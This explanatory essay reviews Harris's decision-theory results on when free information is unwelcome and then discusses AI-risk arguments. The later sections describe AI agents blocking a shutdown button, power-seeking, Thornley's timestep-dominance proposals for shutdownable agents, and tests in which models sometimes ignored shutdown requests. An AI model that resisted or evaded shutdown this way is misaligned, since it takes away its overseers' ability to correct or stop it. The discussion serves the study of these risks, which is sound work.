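David Blackwell and I. J. Good proved that free information about facts can't hurt someone who follows Expected Utility. This fits the intuition that free information is harmless because a person can always ignore it. Peter Wakker showed that people who break one of Expected Utility's central axioms will sometimes refuse free information about facts.

An example from Russell shows how. Someone who is sure of Buchak's theory, with the risk function r(p) = p², must choose between a sure 23 and a gamble on two coin flips. The gamble pays 96 for two heads, 0 for heads then tails, and 32 if the first flip is tails. The chooser values it at 22 overall and so prefers the sure 23. The chooser would value the gamble at 24 after learning that the first flip was heads, and at 32 after learning that it was tails, and so would gamble either way. From the chooser's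 present point of view, hearing the result means swapping a sure 23 for a gamble worth 22, so the chooser prefers not to hear it.

Harris writes that Expected Utility is the only theory under which an agent never refuses free factual information, but this is also true of Maximin and Maximax. Under Maximin, the reason is that ruling out outcomes can't make an option's worst case worse. Under Maximax, it is that the best possible outcome remains possible after at least one of the messages the agent might receive.

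Harris then asks whether free information about decision theories can be unwelcome too. Suppose one of the theories that a chooser takes seriously, called Worse, ranks the options exactly as the chooser already does but gives each a lower value. Learning that Worse is true would make the chooser think less of their choice without changing it. By contrast, someone who learns that they have lost their job can at least use that information to avoid buying a car on credit.

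The following example, which is not in the thesis, uses the 100-or-0 gamble. A chooser whose only option is the gamble is split evenly between Expected Utility and Maximin and averages their verdicts. The gamble is worth 50 under Expected Utility and 0 under Maximin, so its average value is 25. Learning which theory is right would make the gamble worth either 50 or 0, with equal probability. That prospect is worth 25 under Expected Utility and 0 under Maximin, so the average falls to 12.5. The chooser would therefore give up as much as 12.5 in value to avoid finding out.

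Another option makes learning worthwhile only if it is good enough. With a sure 10 available, the chooser would switch to it after learning that Maximin is right, but learning is still worth only 20, less than the present 25. With a sure 20, learning is worth 27.5, so the chooser should welcome it.

### Harris's condition for valuable information

Harris looks for a general condition under which free information is worth having, starting from a requirement called natural boundedness. Under this requirement, a theory at any level must value an option within the range of values the option might have according to the level below. A person who broke this rule might pay more for a lottery ticket than its largest prize, and so be certain to lose money.

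The other condition, weak evaluation dominance, concerns the signal. It holds if no possible message would make the chooser's best option look worse than the best option does now. Harris's main result (Theorem 2.5.2) is that, for choosers who satisfy natural boundedness, free information is never harmful if and only if the signal satisfies weak evaluation dominance.

The "if" part is correct. If every message leaves the chooser at least as well off as now, so does the worst message, and a naturally bounded chooser cannot value the prospect below its worst case.

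The "only if" part fails for individual choosers. The Expected Utility chooser with a sure 4 and an even chance of 10 or 0 expects to gain 2 from learning how the gamble will turn out. But learning that it will pay 0 lowers the value of the best option from 5 to 4, so the signal violates weak evaluation dominance. Harris's proof of this part switches to a chooser who follows Maximin. That chooser isn't harmed in this example either, because the best option is worth 4 under Maximin beforehand and 4 or 10 afterwards.

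A weaker version of the claim is true. Suppose an adviser knows how good the best option will look after each message, but knows only that the chooser's way of weighing these possibilities is naturally bounded. The adviser can then guarantee that the information is harmless only if weak evaluation dominance holds, because the chooser might value the options at their averages but the prospect of learning at its worst case, which here is 4 rather than 5.

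This is too strict a test for real research. A medical trial that might show a promising treatment to be useless would fail it, although that possibility is often a good reason to run the trial. In the author's note, Harris is "pretty sceptical" that the conditions apply to actual decisions.

Natural boundedness also permits some strange choices, as Harris shows with a case called Almost Free. Someone who follows Maximin can learn everything relevant to a decision for one cent. If the worst possible message would not improve the decision, Maximin counts only the lost cent and rejects the offer. The chooser with a sure 4 would do this. (Harris suggests that a Maximin chooser must always refuse, but that is too strong. If a prize is behind one of two doors, Maximin values picking either door at nothing and would pay almost the whole prize to learn which door is right.)

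Harris takes such cases to show that a chooser should always prefer a signal that stochastically dominates another. One signal stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to leave the chooser at or above that level, and for some level it is more likely to. Maximin breaks this rule because it ignores every improvement except in the worst case. Harris treats this as a problem for Buchak's theory in general, since Maximin is one version of it. But versions in which a higher probability of a gain always gets more weight, such as r(p) = p², satisfy the rule.

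### Russell's oracle

Harris's claim to be the first to model the value of information under normative uncertainty is doubtful. Russell's manuscript on the subject is dated July 2021, three months before the thesis, and in it Russell credits Abelard Podgorski with proposing essentially the same decision rule in 2020. The thesis bibliography lists neither of them. Harris's framework is different, though, with its ladder of theories and its price for information.

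Russell's main character, Rita, can keep a sticker worth 32 or gamble it on an even chance of winning a mug worth 96. She gives equal credence to Expected Utility, under which the gamble is worth 48, and Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², under which it is worth 24. An oracle offers to tell her which theory is right. She would then gamble if Expected Utility is right and keep the sticker otherwise.

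Surprisingly, both theories rank consulting the oracle below taking the gamble. Consulting it is worth 40 under Expected Utility, because the oracle might tell Rita to keep the sticker when gambling has the higher average. It is worth 22 under Buchak's theory. Any method that follows the theories when they agree must therefore recommend against consulting the oracle.

Russell proposes using each theory's verdict only for the cases in which that theory is true. If Expected Utility is right, Rita will gamble, which is worth 48 under that theory. If Buchak's theory is right, she will keep the sticker, which is worth 32 under that theory. The average is 40, better than the 36 she gets by averaging the two theories' values for the gamble. Under this rule, asking an oracle which theory is right is never worse than not asking.

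Applying the different methods to the same two cases shows how much the results depend on the method. The figures for Harris's model, and for the 100-or-0 gamble under the other methods, are new calculations.

| | 100-or-0 gamble, split between Expected Utility and Maximin | Rita |
|---|---|---|
| Best option without the oracle | 25 | 36 |
| Oracle, averaging each theory's verdict on the whole plan | 25 | 31 |
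| Oracle, on Harris's model | 12.5 | 38 |
| Oracle, on Russell's rule | 25 | 40 |

In the first case, asking the oracle changes neither what the chooser does nor what happens as a result. Of the three methods, only Harris's model counts asking as harmful, because it treats a lower opinion of the gamble as a loss in itself and then applies the chooser's caution to the risk of that loss. A person who cares only about outcomes has no reason to mind that loss, so the Worse case is weaker evidence that learning about decision theories can be bad for someone.

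The same feature can make useless information attractive. Harris discusses a reader who gives Maximax a little credence and can choose books from a library that stocks propaganda for it. Believing Maximax makes every risky option look better, so the model seems to imply that she should read only the propaganda. Harris replies that the reader's beliefs are irrational, because if she knows the books will persuade her, she should be persuaded already.

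That reply deals with books whose effect she can predict, but she can still be drawn to information because it might be good news. Suppose she has 2% credence in Maximax and 98% in Expected Utility, and the 100-or-0 gamble is her only option. She values it at 51. After consulting an unbiased oracle, she would value it at 50 with 98% probability and at 100 with 2% probability. When she averages over the two theories, she values that prospect at 51.98. She would therefore give up as much as 0.98 in value for an answer that cannot affect what she does.

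Russell's rule avoids both problems. It never leads a chooser to refuse to learn which decision theory is right, but it can lead them to refuse other freely available information. In a modified version of the two-coin gamble, the chooser is unsure whether Expected Utility or Buchak's theory is right, and the gamble pays exactly 23 if Expected Utility is right, however the coins land. Expected Utility then gives no reason to prefer either the gamble or the sure 23, so the choice depends on Buchak's theory. The chooser prefers the sure 23 now but would gamble after hearing the result of the first flip, so they should refuse to hear it.

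Russell does not decide which principle to give up. Perhaps people who are unsure whether caution is rational should sometimes refuse to consult the oracle, or perhaps learning about norms should take priority over learning about facts. The conflict might also support theories like Buchak's, by showing that anyone who takes caution seriously must avoid some information.

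## Two papers in progress on AI risk and shutdown

Harris describes two papers on AI in abstracts on the Future of Life Institute profile. One of them uses stochastic dominance, which Harris also uses in the thesis to compare sources of information. Web searches for the papers' titles find only these abstracts, in which Harris states conclusions without giving proofs or most of the steps.

### Existential risk without a singularity

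An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In a well-known argument, Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others claim that AI could cause such a catastrophe by repeatedly improving itself. An AI system that is good at designing AI systems could improve itself, then use its new abilities to do so again. After enough rounds, perhaps within months, it would be far more intelligent than any human. Philosophers call this rapid rise the singularity or an intelligence explosion. They argue that people could not control such a system and would lose to it if its goals conflicted with theirs.

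In "Existential risk from artificial intelligence in the absence of a singularity", Harris argues that the case for concern about AI does not depend on a singularity. Harris instead makes the weaker assumption that future systems reach "broadly human-level performance", and argues that there would then be plausible paths to an existential catastrophe.

Harris mentions that the idea of rapid self-improvement has "recently come under scrutiny". Harris had summarized one critique, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* by the philosopher David Thorstad, for the Global Priorities Institute. Thorstad expects self-improvement to get harder over time, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Computer hardware doubled in capacity about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies spent vastly more on research. By one estimate, the productivity of that research fell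 by a factor of eighteen. Progress in AI also depends on many components, any of which could hold up the rest, and it may run into physical and financial limits. Better hardware also doesn't translate directly into intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad also finds gaps in the arguments for a singularity. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence suggests at most that this has sometimes been true, but an intelligence explosion requires it to stay true throughout. Bostrom claimed that roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, but the effort was growing quickly.

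Most of this evidence comes from research by humans, and AI systems now do some of that work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but that the models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. That would not refute Thorstad, since AI could take over much of the research and still face diminishing returns. But it makes self-improvement a less remote possibility than when Thorstad's critique first appeared.

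If Harris is right, concern about AI can be justified whichever way that debate is settled. The machine learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna made much the same point years earlier in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), and expected general AI to pose an existential risk even if an intelligence explosion were impossible. Companies and governments have reasons to keep making AI more powerful, so it could pass human ability through ordinary research. It could also copy itself onto thousands of computers, which would make it hard to switch off. Krakovna doubted that slower progress would keep people in control, because institutions might fail to adapt even over several years.

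Harris's abstract does not explain how a human-level system would cause a catastrophe. This is the hardest part of the argument to supply, because a vastly superhuman system might overpower humanity, while a system at roughly human level would need some other advantage. One possible explanation is the argument from power-seeking, which does not depend on a singularity. Staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all try to do both. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent can have several goals at once. Staying in operation might help with one and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Many goals would also be much harder to achieve after an existential catastrophe.

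*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2026) lists other dangers that require no self-improvement, including AI that hacks, deceives people or controls weapons, and people who use AI for bioterrorism. It compares the possible harm to that of a nuclear war or pandemic. But humanity could recover from many such disasters, so Harris would still have to explain why the loss would be permanent. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh 2024) describes how smaller, connected disruptions could make the loss permanent by gradually pushing society past critical thresholds.

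Evidence about current systems gives some support to Harris's focus on human-level ability. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the risk that models with unintended goals would cause a catastrophe. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call this risk low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. If so, much of the reassurance would disappear as capabilities grew. But the review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report.

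Even if Harris's argument succeeds, the singularity could account for most of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a singularity has a 10% chance of happening, and that the chance of catastrophe is 50% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The total risk is then 6.8%. Someone who ruled out a singularity would lower their estimate to 2%, which is still serious but less than a third of the original. Salib similarly holds that doubts about self-improvement should reduce estimates of existential risk without removing the case for careful regulation.

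### Timestep dominance

People could tolerate more risk from a human-level system if they could always turn it off. In "Safe or useful? An impossibility theorem for AI safety", Harris claims that systems that let people do so will not be useful, because they "choose stochastically dominated options". Harris also claims that useful systems will not let people turn them off, because they satisfy "time-step dominance", and takes this to suggest that future AI systems will resist shutdown.

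Harris credits the term to an unpublished manuscript by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, which thanks Harris among others for feedback, divides time into steps and uses a number to represent how far an agent achieves its goals at each step. One option timestep-dominates another if it meets two conditions:

- For every time at which shutdown might come, its expected total up to then is at least as high as the other option's.
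- For at least one of those times, its expected total is higher.

Both options must have the same possible shutdown times, but the probability of each time can differ between them. Under Thornley's Timestep Dominance Principle, an agent always prefers the dominating option.

For example, suppose an agent that makes money can either leave its shutdown button alone or block it. If it leaves the button alone, it has a 90% chance of making $1 before an early shutdown and a 10% chance of making $3 before a later one. Blocking the button costs $1 but makes the later shutdown much more likely, so the agent has a 10% chance of making nothing and a 90% chance of making $2. Blocking earns more on average, $1.80 against $1.20, so an agent that maximised its expected total would block the button. But leaving the button alone earns $1 more whether shutdown comes early or late, so an agent that follows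 Thornley's principle leaves it alone.

Thornley expects this to hold generally, because resisting shutdown takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals. Thornley therefore relies on timestep dominance to stop agents from resisting shutdown, whereas Harris cites it as the reason useful agents will resist.

A new example shows how the principle can still lead to a stochastically dominated choice. The payoffs are totals up to shutdown.

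| Shutdown at | X pays | Chance under X | Y pays | Chance under Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time 1 | 1 | 80% | 1 | 20% |
| Time 2 | 10 | 10% | 9 | 20% |
| Time 3 | 10 | 10% | 10 | 60% |

X gives at least as much as Y at every shutdown time, and more at time 2, so it timestep-dominates Y. But Y stochastically dominates X. Both options are certain to give at least 1, but Y has a higher chance of giving at least 9 (80% compared with 20%) and of giving 10 (60% compared with 20%). Y also has a much higher average, 8 compared with 2.8.

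Y can represent resisting shutdown, since it gives up a little at time 2 to make an early shutdown less likely. An agent that follows Thornley's principle picks X and allows shutdown, but its choice is stochastically dominated. An agent that ranks outcomes by their totals and avoids stochastically dominated options picks Y and resists. Harris describes the same conflict, except that in this example the shutdownable agent is the one that satisfies timestep dominance. Harris may have applied the term to the wrong kind of system in the abstract, or Thornley's manuscript may have used it differently. Settling this would require the manuscript or Harris's full paper.

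Resisting shutdown does not always create this conflict. In Thornley's button example, blocking has the higher average but does not stochastically dominate leaving the button alone, because it has a 10% chance of making nothing. Resisting can be stochastically dominant only if it makes the worst outcomes no worse and no more likely. A general theorem would need to show either that the conflict is common or that a system that fails in a few cases of it is not useful.

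### Can a shutdownable agent be useful?

Thornley accepts a drawback close to the one Harris describes. Suppose an agent can either work honestly or steal. Working earns $1 at each step, with a 99% chance of continuing until step 100. Stealing earns $2 at the first step and $1 at each later one, but with a 99% chance of shutdown at step 2. Working earns about $98 on average and stealing about $3. Stealing still timestep-dominates working, because it earns $1 more for any given shutdown step.

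Thornley argues that any shutdownable agent must be reckless in this way. The choice between working honestly and stealing can have exactly the same payoffs and probabilities as the choice between disabling the shutdown button and getting on with the job. An agent that considers only how much money it makes, and when, must treat the two choices alike, so if it works honestly instead of stealing, it will also disable the button. Thornley prefers the reckless agent because people can shut it down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

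Such agents can still make long-term investments, since timestep dominance does not favour either option when one pays more if shutdown comes early and the other pays more if it comes late. They can also wait for traffic before crossing a road, because a collision that disables the agent does not count as someone pressing the shutdown button.

There is also a more direct reply to the charge that X is a bad choice. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent prefers 10 to 9 if shutdown comes at time 2 either way, but has no preference between 10 with shutdown at time 2 and 1 with shutdown at time 1. Thornley argues that it would give up nothing to change when shutdown comes, much as someone with no favourite ice cream flavour would not bribe the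 seller to rig a wheel that picks one. Stochastic dominance requires a ranking of all the outcomes, which this agent lacks. It therefore has no reason to think that Y gives it a better chance of a good outcome, so choosing X is not a mistake by its own standards.

But the agent's user may well rank the outcomes. If the numbers are dollars in the user's bank account, 10 is better than 1 no matter when the agent shuts down, and the user would want it to choose Y. Thornley's reply shows that the agent need not be irrational, but not that it is as useful as one that resists.

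Thorstad makes a similar criticism of experiments based on Thornley's proposal. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Carissa Cullen and colleagues describe agents trained to choose randomly between different lengths of operation. These agents were significantly less likely to make sacrifices to influence when they shut down, even in new environments. In simple grid worlds, where agents collect coins, they also scored close to the maximum for usefulness. But that score only measures how well an agent did compared with the best possible result in the time it ran. Thorstad describes a case in which an agent can press a button to run for five steps instead of two and collect more coins. An ordinary agent tends to press it, while an agent trained to choose randomly presses it only some of the time. Both can get a perfect score, no matter how many coins the second agent misses by not pressing the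 button.

Harris's other claim, that useful systems will resist shutdown, also has some support in Thornley's work. Suppose that, for any two outcomes, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them, and that it prefers a long run that makes $2 to a long run that makes $1. If it is indifferent between some short run and the $1 long run, it must prefer the $2 long run to that short run. If long runs can make many different amounts, the agent can be indifferent between the short run and at most one of them. It will therefore often have a reason to delay shutdown or bring it about. Thornley proves more general results in a 2025 article in *Philosophical Studies*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, such agents will "often" try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button. This is weaker than Harris's claim that useful systems will not let people turn them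 off.

Thorstad objects that these results leave out what an agent learns when someone asks it to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a useful agent might normally prefer to keep running, but treat a shutdown request as a warning that continuing could be disastrous. If it cares about avoiding disaster or respecting people's wishes, it may then prefer to stop. Thornley doubts that developers can reliably train agents to care about these things. Harris's theorem would have to rule out such agents or show that they are not useful.

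Current AI systems usually comply with shutdown requests. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of coding and other computer tasks. The models could check whether a request was genuine, and they failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases across three sets of tasks. No model complied every time. The low rates are evidence against the idea that any system useful enough for this work will resist shutdown. They are weaker evidence about Harris's prediction for future systems, which may have more consistent goals and more to lose by stopping.
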